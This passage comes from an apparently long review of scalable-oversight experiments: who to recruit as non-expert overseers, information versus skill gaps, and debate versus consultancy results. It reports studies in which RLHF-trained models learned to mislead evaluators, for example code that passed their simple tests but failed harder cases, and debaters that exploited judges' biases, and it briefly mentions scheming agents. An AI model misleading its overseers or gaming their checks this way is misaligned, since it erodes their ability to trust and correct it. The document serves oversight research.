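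The simplest safeguard is to record each person's answer and confidence on every question before they see anything from the model. Researchers can then calculate what each person would have scored under answer-or-defer, by keeping their confident first answers and replacing the rest with the model's, and compare that with their actual score. This calculation doesn't assume independence, and the records also show which correct answers people abandoned after seeing the model's output.

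Asking participants for a first answer may change what they do next. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) cites earlier findings that people rely less on AI advice if they have to decide before seeing it. Researchers should therefore ask for first answers in every condition they compare.

A study with an open-consultancy comparison group still needs a comparison with pure deference, which means accepting every answer the model gives. In the Prolific study, people who simply conversed with the model scored six points below deference, so a protocol could beat them by five points and still score below deference.

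### Overseers who cannot use the help

If questions are so hard that participants score near chance, those participants may also be unable to use any assistance. Someone with no legal training, for example, can ask the right question about hearsay and still not understand the answer.

The Upwork study may have run into this. Experts reviewed the six research questions that GPT-4 had generated for each of the 12 problems it answered wrongly. They judged that at least one question for every problem could lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. On average, though, only 39% of the questions could, and participants had to pick them out themselves. The research questions made no difference to how often people answered those 12 problems correctly. It is hard to tell from a null result like this whether the protocol was poor or the overseers lacked the background to benefit from it.

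Researchers can make such a result easier to interpret by adding a second group with some training in the subject, while still recording everyone's first answers. If the protocol helps that group on questions they initially got wrong, but not complete novices, the novices probably lacked the background to use it. Each group needs a comparison group without the protocol, because someone who guesses wrong on a two-option question and then guesses again will be right half the time.

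### Later studies with human judges

In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as consultant. They used an easier form of open consultancy than the one Fabien Roger had in mind when he introduced the term in 2024, in which the consultant is a model trained to make its chosen answers convincing.

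No later study appears to have filled this gap. Several have found that debate beats consultancy, but they assigned the consultant its answer so that it argued for the wrong one half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19 and found 70.1% accuracy after debate, compared with 60.0% after consultancy. Carro and colleagues, who used the same kind of consultant, found that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group. Because the debate group started ten points lower, it is fairer to compare final scores, which differed by about nine points, than gains. In both studies, a judge who always deferred to the consultant would have scored 50%. If the consultant chose its own answer and was right 75% of the time, the same judges would have to score above 75% to do better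 than deferring.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind did get higher accuracy by adding human judgments than by deferring to the AI, though in a different kind of study. Their AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models and was right on 87.7% of them. They kept its verdicts where it was confident and gave the remaining 280 sentences to people recruited through Prolific. The combined verdicts were 89.3% accurate. This rose to 91.3% when the raters could also see the search results and quotations that the fact-checker had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. Showing raters its verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely too much on the fact-checker.

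This resembles answer-or-defer with the roles reversed, because people decided only where the model was unsure. On those 280 sentences, the raters were right 71.3% of the time without help and the model 60.5%, so the ordering U < M did not hold there. The combined figures imply that the evidence raised the raters' accuracy to about 85%, a large improvement even though they were already more accurate than the model. In later rounds, as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping.

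## Non-experts created by withholding text or time

An experimenter creates an information gap by withholding a text, a fact or time from people who could otherwise do the task, whereas a skill gap is a difference in knowledge or training that the overseers bring with them. One way to tell which gap a study has is to give the overseers whatever is missing. If they then do about as well as the experts, the gap was one of information. Jain and colleagues' raters became much more accurate once they could see the fact-checker's search results, so they had mostly lacked evidence. Someone who can't tell whether a surgeon chose the right operation usually lacks knowledge or training that a page of search results wouldn't supply.

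A reader commenting on Cotra's 2021 proposal pointed out that overseers are easy to find if researchers take people who could solve the task and give them too little time or withhold some relevant facts. Bowman and colleagues did this by giving readers five minutes with a long story, and much of the research on debate with human judges has used some version of the method.

### A long story and very little time

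For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues recruited 194 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers had 90 seconds to answer each two-option question about a QuALITY story. Writers who had read the story prepared a short argument for each option, with up to three supporting quotations. For some questions the workers saw only the story, for others the story and the quotations, and for others the arguments as well.

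With the story alone, they were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong option. The quotations raised this to between 72% and 74%. With the arguments added, accuracy was 68% to 72%, so the arguments gave no clear benefit beyond the quotations.

The two arguments had been written independently, so neither debater could expose the other's mistakes. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), therefore added a round of counter-arguments. The researchers tried out 32 judges from Upwork, kept the 16 who did best, and gave them five minutes for each judgment. Judges who saw the story and quotations answered correctly 74.8% of the time, and those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments did so 72.2% of the time. In the remaining cases they were wrong or abstained.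 When the researchers changed the bonuses to reward abstaining below 75% confidence, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. Neither difference was significant.

Time was hard to withhold. The typical worker in the first study answered after 54 to 69 seconds, well before the limit, and giving people 120 seconds instead of 60 made almost no difference in a pilot. Workers earned a fixed sum per task plus a bonus for each correct answer, so they had a reason to hurry whatever the limit was. The size of the gap therefore depended partly on how long each person was willing to search.

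### Judges who never see the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from judges altogether. Their 19 participants all worked for New York University, including twelve undergraduates from its debate team and six members of the research team, who presumably knew what the study was meant to show. Participants took turns debating and judging. Because only access to the text made someone an expert, the same person could argue about one story as an expert and then judge a debate about another as a non-expert.

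Each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software had verified. The judge could question both and decided when to stop. The researchers scored judges by

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge extended the debate. The penalty for length protected the information gap, because debaters with unlimited turns could eventually have quoted the whole story. In practice they revealed about 3.5% of it.

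The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one person argued for an answer that was correct half the time. They also ran both protocols with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants. The table adds the share of the gap closed between an assumed unaided accuracy of 50% and the researchers' estimated upper bound of 92.5%. Nobody measured unaided accuracy, but judges began 91% of debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

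| | Sessions | Judge accuracy (%) | Share of the gap closed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84 | 0.80 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74 | 0.56 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78 | 0.66 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80 | 0.71 |

Deferring to these consultants would have closed none of the gap, so the judges' own evaluation mattered even in consultancy. When people did the arguing, debate beat consultancy by ten points (p = 0.04). The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the researchers added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates.

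With GPT-4 there was no significant difference, partly because the model was bad at deceiving the judge. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. This result is weak evidence about later models. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid QuALITY stories from the judges and used language models as debaters, but they found an advantage for debate, with both people and models as judges. More persuasive debaters also led to more accurate judgments.

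The contrast with Parrish and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the two teams made different comparisons. Parrish's team compared arguments plus quotations with quotations alone. Michael and colleagues had no condition in which judges saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so their study can't separate the value of the debate from the value of the evidence it brought out. Consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did, so the quantity of evidence doesn't explain the result. But a dishonest consultant could choose what to leave out. In 52% of the mistaken judgments in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant.

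In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate's advantage on QuALITY weakens when judges can see the passage. They take this as a sign that some of the gains came from finding evidence rather than judging it better.

### The case for withholding information

The main attraction of this approach is that almost anyone can take part, although recruiters still have to screen people. They need participants who would succeed at the task if they had the text, whereas a skill-gap study needs people who fail it unaided. A poor reader would bring a skill gap into the experiment. Parrish and colleagues therefore admitted only Mechanical Turk workers who scored above 90% on questions about short passages, and 249 of 400 candidates passed. For the follow-up, they preferred applicants who had been teachers, writers or lawyers over programmers and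 doctors, although a lawyer would be a poor choice of non-expert for a skill-gap study on contract law.

When the hidden text is an obscure story, participants also have little of the prior knowledge that makes answer-or-defer a problem in studies of law or medicine. The same people can become experts by reading the story, so the researchers don't need to find and pay specialists.

Experimenters can set the size of the knowledge gap more precisely by withholding text than by trying to adjust what a participant knows about a subject such as surgery. In the study by Michael and colleagues, each debater could quote up to 250 characters per round, so a round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story. Debates between people averaged 2.7 rounds, while revealing the whole story would have taken more than 50. Researchers could vary the quotation limit to measure its effect on judges' accuracy.

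The answer key is also easy to check, because any careful reader can do it, and it is much easier to find several people to read a story than several surgeons to review a case. Michael and colleagues used only questions that all of QuALITY's untimed readers had answered correctly. Even so, when the debaters rated the official answer after each debate, they considered it fully arguable 10% of the time and more likely wrong than right 3% of the time. The estimated upper bound of 92.5% comes from those ratings.

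### What a quotation can settle

The objection to creating non-experts this way is that the judge already has every concept the task requires. One QuALITY question asks whether an alien ship's main concern is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters or to bounty hunters pursuing them. A writer in the follow-up study by Parrish and colleagues answered the bounty-hunter argument with a line the ship speaks: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." Anyone who reads English can see that this line counts against the bounty-hunter answer.

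Suppose the question is whether a surgeon should operate tonight or wait until morning. A debater can quote a real guideline word for word, and a judge without medical training still won't know whether it applies to this patient. If the opposing debater quotes an exception from the next page, the judge has no way to decide between the two quotations. The same problem arises in law when the meaning of a statute depends on how courts have read it.

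Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only "a limited notion of expertise gap" and that their results may not extend to differences in reasoning or to larger gaps in knowledge. They excluded questions that untimed readers thought a sentence or two of context could answer, so the task was harder than looking up a line, and judges often had to piece together several clues. But any practised reader can do that with a story, unlike interpreting a patient's scans, which few people can do.

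### Tasks with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested whether results carry over, using language models as judges. They ran nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, including QuALITY, the debaters could see an article that the judge could not. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics and logic, everyone saw the same material and the gap came from using a weaker model as the judge. They used GPQA, a benchmark of very difficult questions, in both groups.

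When the article was hidden, judges were more accurate after a debate than when they answered alone, but no more accurate than judges who read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy easy to beat when the consultant can't choose its answer. For a sandwiching experiment, the comparison with answering alone matters more, because the share of the gap closed is measured from the unaided baseline.

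This is only indirect evidence about people. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that the models' training prepared them better for answering questions than for judging debates, which could have hidden a real benefit.

Elasky and colleagues found clearer gains without hiding anything. They gave language-model judges programming and logic problems along with a stronger model's proposed solution. In the baseline, judges also received the stronger model's argument for its solution. In the debate, they received that argument plus a critic's agreement or disagreement, with reasons. They scored judges on how well they identified both correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two.

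The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairs. It does suggest a better version of the objection, in which the overseer's ability to check what a critic points to may matter more than whether the experimenter has hidden a text. A critic of a computer program can name an input on which the program fails, which gives the judge something to check, as a quotation from a story does, but a layperson can check few claims about surgery.

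There is some evidence that people, too, can sometimes benefit from debate without an artificial information gap. Carro and colleagues withheld no text, and their participants were still about nine points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. The debaters had no story to quote from, so participants had to decide whom to believe.

The task was still closer to reading a story than to practising medicine. Carro and colleagues explain that their questions were hard because the facts were unfamiliar, not because the reasoning was long. A participant who came to accept that supersonic airliners had once flown could answer several related questions. Even so, participants who read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question on another scored 58.4%, not significantly above chance. The one-turn debate in *Confirmation bias*, on subjects such as law and medicine, did not reliably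 raise overall accuracy either.

Carro and colleagues' participants scored 58% after debates, far below the 84% that Michael and colleagues' judges reached in debates about hidden stories, but the type of gap is only one possible reason. Michael and colleagues' judges were mostly experienced debaters who could question both sides and learned the correct answer after every session, whereas Carro and colleagues' participants each saw a single debate. Measuring the effect of the gap itself would require testing the same people with the same protocol and questions, with and without the text.

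### Manipulated debates about detective stories

Information gaps are also useful for studying how judges go wrong. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, analysed the verdicts of 369 people recruited through Prolific. Each person read one debate about a detective story they had not seen. Two language models debated, each accusing a different suspect, and only one suspect was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers had generated one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment, using logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon, extra length, or anchoring (the tendency to give undue weight to whatever comes first). That side accused the guilty suspect in half of these debates and the innocent one in the other half.

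The manipulations shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This figure is half the difference between how often participants chose a side when its own speeches were manipulated and how often they chose it when its opponent's speeches were. Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own. Liu and colleagues had tested the manipulated debates on six language models and kept only those that moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to techniques selected because they looked likely to work.

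Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. But there were only four stories, and each had the same speaking order in all its debates, so the difference could also have arisen because two of the stories were easier than the other two. The two figures average about 52%, little better than guessing.

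Reading the story might not have helped them much. The researchers had chosen as the wrong answer the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzle most often thought guilty, so many people who had the full text had evidently reached the wrong conclusion. Judged by whether supplying the missing text would close the gap, part of this gap was one of skill.

The manipulations would probably also work on people with a skill gap. Liu and colleagues' participants knew what a motive and an alibi were and were still swayed, whereas someone without medical training can't tell empty jargon from terms that a doctor needs. But the participants also couldn't look anything up in the story, which may have made them easier to sway. Adding a comparison group with access to the story would show how much this affected the results.

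### Matching the claim to the gap

A study with an information gap can show that a protocol gets decisive evidence to someone who will understand it, and how a consultant misleads a competent judge by leaving things out. Because recruitment and checking are cheap, such a study is a good way to compare protocols and discard weak ones before hiring specialists. It can't show that laypeople could supervise a model on medicine or law. Showing that would require overseers who lack the training, which makes recruitment harder and the answer key more expensive.

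Researchers who study a skill gap can still create an information gap by accident, if the debaters have a document that the overseers don't. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Laypeople and law graduates answer two-option questions about a legal dispute, with or without the case file. Their accuracies without any debate, in per cent, are:

| | Without the file | With the file |
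|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 50 | 62 |
| Law graduates | 55 | 90 |

Suppose the researchers hide the file and let both groups judge debates between models that have it. The law graduates rise from 55% to 80%, closing 25 of the 35 points (71%) between them and graduates who have the file. The laypeople rise from 50% to 64%, closing 14 of the 40 points (35%) between them and the same graduates. A researcher who recruited only law graduates would report closing about twice as much of the gap as one who recruited only laypeople, using the same protocol.

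Even the 35% overstates how much the debate improved the laypeople's legal judgment. Giving them the file alone would have raised their accuracy by 12 points, only two fewer than the debate did. Without a group of laypeople who had the file, the researchers would probably have credited the debate with all 14 points.

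## Laypeople, trained judges and specialists from other fields

In the hypothetical legal study, neither law graduates nor laypeople could do the task without the case file, but the same debate helped the law graduates far more. People fail at a task for different reasons, and the reason affects what help they can use. Researchers choosing participants to stand in for the overseers of a system more capable than any human therefore have to decide what training or information those participants should lack.

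The main candidates are ordinary online workers, judges whom researchers have trained or selected for good judgment, and specialists working outside their own field.

### What each candidate lacks

An overseer needs knowledge of the field, general reasoning, research skill, motivation and command of the language. A developer whose system outperforms everyone could still hire people with the last four, but nobody whose knowledge of the field matches the system's. A good stand-in for such an overseer should therefore lack knowledge of the field but be as strong as possible in everything else. The table gives reasonable expectations for each candidate, which a study would still have to check.

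| | Online worker | Trained or selected judge | Specialist outside their field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Usually lacking | Usually lacking | Lacking in a distant field, partial in a neighbouring one |
| General reasoning | Varies widely | Good, if the selection works | Usually good |
| Research skill | Varies widely | Depends on the training | Usually good, but practised on other sources |
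| Motivation | Often weak, especially if pay rewards speed | Usually better | Often strong, but their time is expensive |
| Language | Varies by platform | Easy to test in advance | Lacks the other field's technical terms |

The other four abilities are poor substitutes for domain knowledge. In an example from *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a novice might judge an AI's answer about a medical condition by its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether the answer identifies an emergency and separates established treatments from contested ones. A careful novice can learn to ignore the tone but still won't know which treatments are contested.

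There is less evidence about how much general reasoning matters. In *Confirmation bias*, participants in the Prolific experiment also took four reasoning tests. Scores on the numeracy test (0.25) and the syllogism test (0.15) correlated weakly with accuracy on the main task, and the other two showed no relationship. But each person answered only four main-task questions, so luck had a large effect on their accuracy, which would have weakened any correlation.

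The same experiment tested whether motivation mattered by telling half of the participants that they could earn a £6 bonus. Telling them made no detectable difference. The bonus was a poor incentive because participants could earn it only if an AI that imitated their questioning became at least ten percentage points more accurate, and nobody achieved that. For the later Upwork experiment, the researchers admitted only freelancers who had shown commitment in a small trial version. Even then, at least one participant handed the work to somebody else, which the rules allowed.

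Online workers' prior opinions can also affect their accuracy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited both people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and people who were sceptical of it. Those who accepted the consensus were right 65.5% of the time when a consultant argued for their initial view and 52.6% when the consultant argued against it. Debate helped this group more than it helped the sceptics, so a protocol's measured benefit can depend on the mix of opinions among the people a platform supplies.

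### Laypeople judging experts

To study human judges before AI systems could debate in ordinary language, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people play every part. Two experts debate a question whose answer is settled in their field, one arguing honestly and the other lying, and a layperson decides whom to believe. The expertise could be in science or law, but also in a sport, a hobby or local customs, which makes debaters easier to find. The debaters must know more than the judge, the false answer must be plausible, and the judge needs some facts to check, such as a sentence that each debater may quote from Wikipedia.

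They tried this informally with questions from theoretical computer science. In one debate, even the layperson who had been present throughout believed the liar, having misunderstood the question. That judge had said little, so the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater.

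Irving and Askell don't treat these debates as data, but the first one shows that someone can reason well and still misread a question in an unfamiliar field. This can happen with both laypeople and out-of-field specialists, so researchers should check that overseers understand the questions before drawing conclusions about their judgment.

### The threshold conjecture

Irving and Askell conjecture that debate amplifies a judge's strengths or weaknesses, so it would work only for judges above some threshold of ability. A strong judge can follow arguments they could not have invented and abandon a bias once a debater exposes it, but a weak judge would reward arguments that flatter their biases, and the debaters would learn to make more of them.

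Majority voting shows how a threshold can arise. If 11 people vote independently on a two-option question and each has probability p of being right, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(11, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(11 − k), summed from k = 6 to k = 11

If 11 judges vote independently on a question with two possible answers, the majority is right about 75% of the time when each judge has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 25% of the time when each has a 40% chance. Voting therefore raises accuracy when judges are better than chance and lowers it when they are worse. Debate works differently and its threshold may not be 50%, but a small difference in judges' ability could have a similarly large effect.

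Irving and Askell call the conjecture "only intuition" and give several reasons for doubt. There could be a very wide middle range between the judges for whom debate works and those for whom it fails, which would make the threshold of little practical use. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. If there is a threshold, nobody knows whether people in general are above it.

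The possibility that the threshold varies between questions matters most for recruitment. Suppose each of the 11 voters is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% on the other half. Each averages 60%, which looks safely above chance. The majority vote is right about 99% of the time on the first half and 25% on the second, or 62% overall, barely better than a single voter. Researchers couldn't tell from an average score that voting had lowered accuracy on the second half.

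### Superjudges

If some people are above the threshold, researchers could look for them. Irving and Askell take their model from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which found amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" kept their accuracy for years, improved with practice and did better in teams. Brief training in probability also helped ordinary forecasters for at least a year. Irving and Askell hope researchers can similarly find, train or assemble "superjudges".

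The analogy has an important weakness, because forecasters eventually learn whether an event happened, while an overseer of a system more capable than any person would get little reliable feedback. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* cites a 1992 paper by Shanteau, who argued that experts are most competent where they can break problems into parts, use verifiable standards and get regular feedback. Researchers can train judges on questions with known answers, but the skill then has to transfer to questions without them.

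Irving and Askell consider this an open question. They note that expertise often fails to carry over to other fields but think the ability to evaluate arguments might. If it carries over only weakly, judges selected for high scores in one subject will lose much of their advantage in another through regression to the mean. The top tenth of a normally distributed group averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If scores in the two subjects correlate at 0.3, those judges should average only 0.3 × 1.75, or about 0.5, standard deviations above the mean in the new subject. With a standard deviation of eight percentage points, their advantage would fall from 14 points to about four.

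Existing data contain few signs of superjudges. In the Upwork experiment from *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, and the standard deviation of their scores was four to six percentage points. Luck would produce roughly that spread even if everyone were equally able. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between questions (a standard deviation of 0.85 on the log-odds scale) were also much larger than differences between people (0.29).

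But two of the ten people who researched the questions without the model outscored all 106 freelancers, which would be hard to explain by luck. People may differ in research skill in ways that disappear when they read a model's persuasive answer before researching. Ten volunteers are too few to establish this, but testing candidates both with and without the model would be worthwhile.

In the Prolific experiment, the researchers also tried to copy successful judges. They gave GPT-3.5 a conversation from each participant and told it to imitate that person's questioning on 72 new questions, where it normally scored 75%. Imitating one participant raised its score to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the long conversations gave the model more opportunity to reconsider its answers. The best result was probably also partly luck, since it was the highest of 192 participants.

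Researchers can't find superjudges just by asking about experience. In Liu and colleagues' study of debates about detective stories, judges who reported more experience of judging or taking part in debates, or more familiarity with detective stories, were no more accurate. Participants who knew about the bias that a speech exploited were no better at resisting it. Those most confident in their verdicts were right less than half the time. Researchers would have to select judges by measured performance, preferably in more than one subject.

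### Skilled evaluators with a few minutes

The right skills may not be enough if overseers have little time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) recruited evaluators whose backgrounds suited the task but gave them only a few minutes to check each output. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that get high ratings from people or from a program that predicts people's ratings. The study tested whether RLHF makes wrong outputs harder to recognise.

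For questions about QuALITY stories, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each practised on ten arguments. The researchers kept 35 people, removing those who were wrong too often, particularly if they agreed blindly with the model. For programming problems, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, all with Python experience. They kept ten, after excluding people who cheated or did careless work.

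Wen and colleagues compared outputs from before and after RLHF without telling the evaluators which were which. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer with the story available, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more for correct judgments than for incorrect ones ($3 versus $1.50 on the reading task). Wen and colleagues trained one version of the reading model using ratings of arguments about stories, and another using general preferences from a public website for comparing chatbots.

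| | Reading, story ratings | Reading, general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after RLHF (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong judgments, before and after (%) | 42.9, 58.5 | 40.8, 48.2 | 31.3, 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after (%) | 41.0, 65.1 | 46.7, 70.2 | 29.6, 47.9 |

Approval rose although the models became barely more accurate. With the story ratings, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

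The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes in both cases. The programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet nine out of ten made more errors. In a pilot, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that often passed the evaluators' tests but failed on harder cases, and its code was also more difficult to read.

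This is a strong reason not to assume that relevant skill makes someone an adequate overseer. But we can't tell from the study how much of the problem was due to limited time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare evaluators of different ability, and suggest studying people with more or less skill. An experienced software tester with an hour might have caught many of the bad programs, and so might the same students if someone had taught them to write harder tests.

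### Specialists as non-experts in GPQA

Specialists had far more time in GPQA, a benchmark that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023 for research on scalable oversight. They wanted questions that even capable people with a search engine would usually get wrong. They hired 61 people through Upwork who had or were pursuing doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry. The question writers, the experts who checked the questions and the non-experts who tried to answer them all came from this pool.

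A writer produced a four-option question in their field, and another specialist in that field answered it and suggested improvements. The writer could then revise it before a second specialist answered. Three specialists from other fields then tried the question and could use anything on the web except AI assistants. They spent more than 35 minutes on it on average.

Rein and colleagues paid the specialists almost $100 an hour on average, including bonuses. Non-experts earned a large bonus for each correct answer, which gave them a reason to keep looking. Writers earned more when the experts answered correctly and the non-experts failed. The whole project cost about $120,000.

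The table gives accuracy, in per cent, for the 546 questions collected before any filtering. The last column uses the formula for K, the share of answers participants know. With web access, K also includes answers they could find.

| | Questions | Same-field experts | Specialists from other fields | Known or found (K, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 105 | 66.7 | 43.2 | 24 |
| Physics | 227 | 57.3 | 32.5 | 10 |
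| Chemistry | 214 | 72.0 | 31.4 | 9 |
| All | 546 | 64.8 | 34.1 | 12 |

Same-field experts disagreed with the question writer on about 35% of the questions. In a quarter of those cases, they later identified a clear mistake of their own, and counting these answers as correct raises their accuracy to about 74%. The other disagreements include mistakes they didn't recognise, flawed questions and questions outside their subspecialty.

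The non-experts scored 34% overall, only nine percentage points above guessing. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes them as highly skilled, and they had time and a financial incentive. Their low score is therefore much stronger evidence of missing domain knowledge than a similar score would be from hurried online workers, such as those in Parrish and colleagues' first study, who typically answered in about a minute.

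However, the score was low partly because Rein and colleagues gave writers a financial incentive to produce questions that non-experts would get wrong. The ten freelancers who researched the questions in *Confirmation bias* had about half as much time but scored 73% with two options, which gives a K of 46%. The difference between 12% and 46% is probably due more to the questions than to the people, so a recruiter can't assume that specialists will be non-experts on every technical question outside their field.

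GPQA shows that researchers can recruit capable, motivated people and still create a large skill gap. But it measured only what people could do without a model, so it didn't test whether they could supervise one. An experimenter would also need a weaker model than today's best, which scores 96.3% on the hardest subset, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, well above the experts' accuracy on the full collection.

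### A chemist on molecular biology

Specialists from other fields scored 43% on GPQA's biology questions, about 11 points higher than on physics or chemistry. Most of the biology questions concern molecular biology, and some of the people answering them were chemists. A chemist knows how proteins fold and how enzymes speed up reactions, and can read a molecular biology paper without looking up every term. An astrophysicist probably knows much less about this.

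A pooled average can hide the difference. Suppose chemists gave half of the biology answers and were right 53% of the time, while physicists gave the other half and were right 33% of the time. The average would be 43%, but K would be 37% for the chemists and 11% for the physicists. With a model that is right 75% of the time, the answer-or-defer strategy would put the chemists about nine points above the model and the physicists less than three. If a study recruited only chemists, much of its apparent success could come from their training in chemistry.

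The biology score may also have been higher because the answers were easier to find online or the questions needed fewer steps of reasoning. Comparing chemists and physicists on the same biology questions would help show whether the questions were the cause. If both groups scored 43%, the questions would be the more likely cause. About 90 answers from each group should usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the 20 points in the example, but more would be needed if the answers came from only a few people or questions.

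Researchers should decide whether two fields are distant by testing people from each field on questions from the other. Department names are a poor guide, because a physical chemist may know more quantum mechanics than an astronomer does. Testing both groups is necessary because a chemist may know some molecular biology while a molecular biologist knows little organic synthesis.

Specialists from related fields could still serve as the partly trained comparison group that helps explain why complete novices fail. But their partial knowledge can also mislead them. A chemist might apply a rule that works in a test tube to a living cell, where it fails, and a persuasive model could exploit the chemist's confidence in that rule.

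### Average or best-available overseers

To test whether a protocol would work with the raters a developer can hire in large numbers, researchers should recruit ordinary workers and give them the pay, training and time that those raters would have. Wen and colleagues point out that companies evaluate and train models on ratings from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each comparison. Irving and Askell couldn't rule out that aligning an advanced system would require tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short judgments. Developers could not staff work on that scale with superjudges or people with doctorates.

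The argument for recruiting the best available people is that developers can choose their overseers. Irving and Askell describe alignment as closer to engineering than to the study of typical human behaviour. Developers can train judges and remove those who give poor data, as long as this doesn't introduce too much bias. Some decisions are also rare and important enough to justify the expense. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals. The paper warns that oversight protocols assume one person can judge each such subproblem correctly, although experts may disagree. To test whether a protocol can work with anyone at all, researchers should recruit the most capable people who lack the domain knowledge.

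For that question, specialists from a distant field are probably the best stand-ins for future overseers, provided the researchers also train them in the protocol. They mainly lack subject knowledge, a deficit that no developer could avoid by hiring better people. Future overseers may also have to work partly outside their own fields, because an answer from a very capable system may draw on several fields at once. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* addresses such tasks, which exceed any single expert's ability.

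Specialists from other fields are an imperfect match for the future overseers they stand in for. A future overseer of medical AI could be an excellent doctor who knows the terms and can check many of the steps, even if the system knows more, whereas a physicist judging surgery lacks the basics. Experiments with distant specialists may therefore make oversight look harder than it would be for the best doctors, at least on questions that stay within medicine.

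Success with average workers is encouraging because better overseers could probably do at least as well. Failure with the best available people is a serious problem because a developer would have nobody better to turn to. Failure by average workers and success by a few exceptional judges are harder to interpret, since the workers may have failed because they didn't care enough, and the judges may have succeeded with a protocol that nobody could use on a large scale.

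A study could recruit across the whole range and use the results to test the threshold conjecture. In an invented example, researchers sort people into three groups by how well they judged an earlier set of debates. All three groups score about 50% unaided on new two-option questions, and the model is right 75% of the time. After debates, the groups score 68%, 74% and 83%. Only the top group does better than it would by deferring to the model, so the threshold for this protocol and subject lies between the middle group's ability and the top group's. The researchers would then repeat the test with the same people in another subject. If the top group fell to 75% there, its members would be good at judging one kind of question rather than superjudges.

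## Credentials, screening tests and other proxies for expertise

Testing every candidate's judgment in two subjects takes time and money, so most recruiters instead rely on proxies for expertise, which are signs that are easier to observe, such as a degree or a quiz score. A proxy is more useful the more closely it tracks accuracy on questions like those in the study.

Sandwiching experiments need proxies for expertise both to find experts and to keep knowledgeable people out of the non-expert group. A proxy that works for one purpose can fail for the other. Most practising contract lawyers know contract law, so a law licence is a reasonable first filter for experts. But excluding licence holders from the non-expert group would still admit a landlord who may know a lot of relevant law from ten years of tenancy disputes.

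### Degrees, job titles and years of experience

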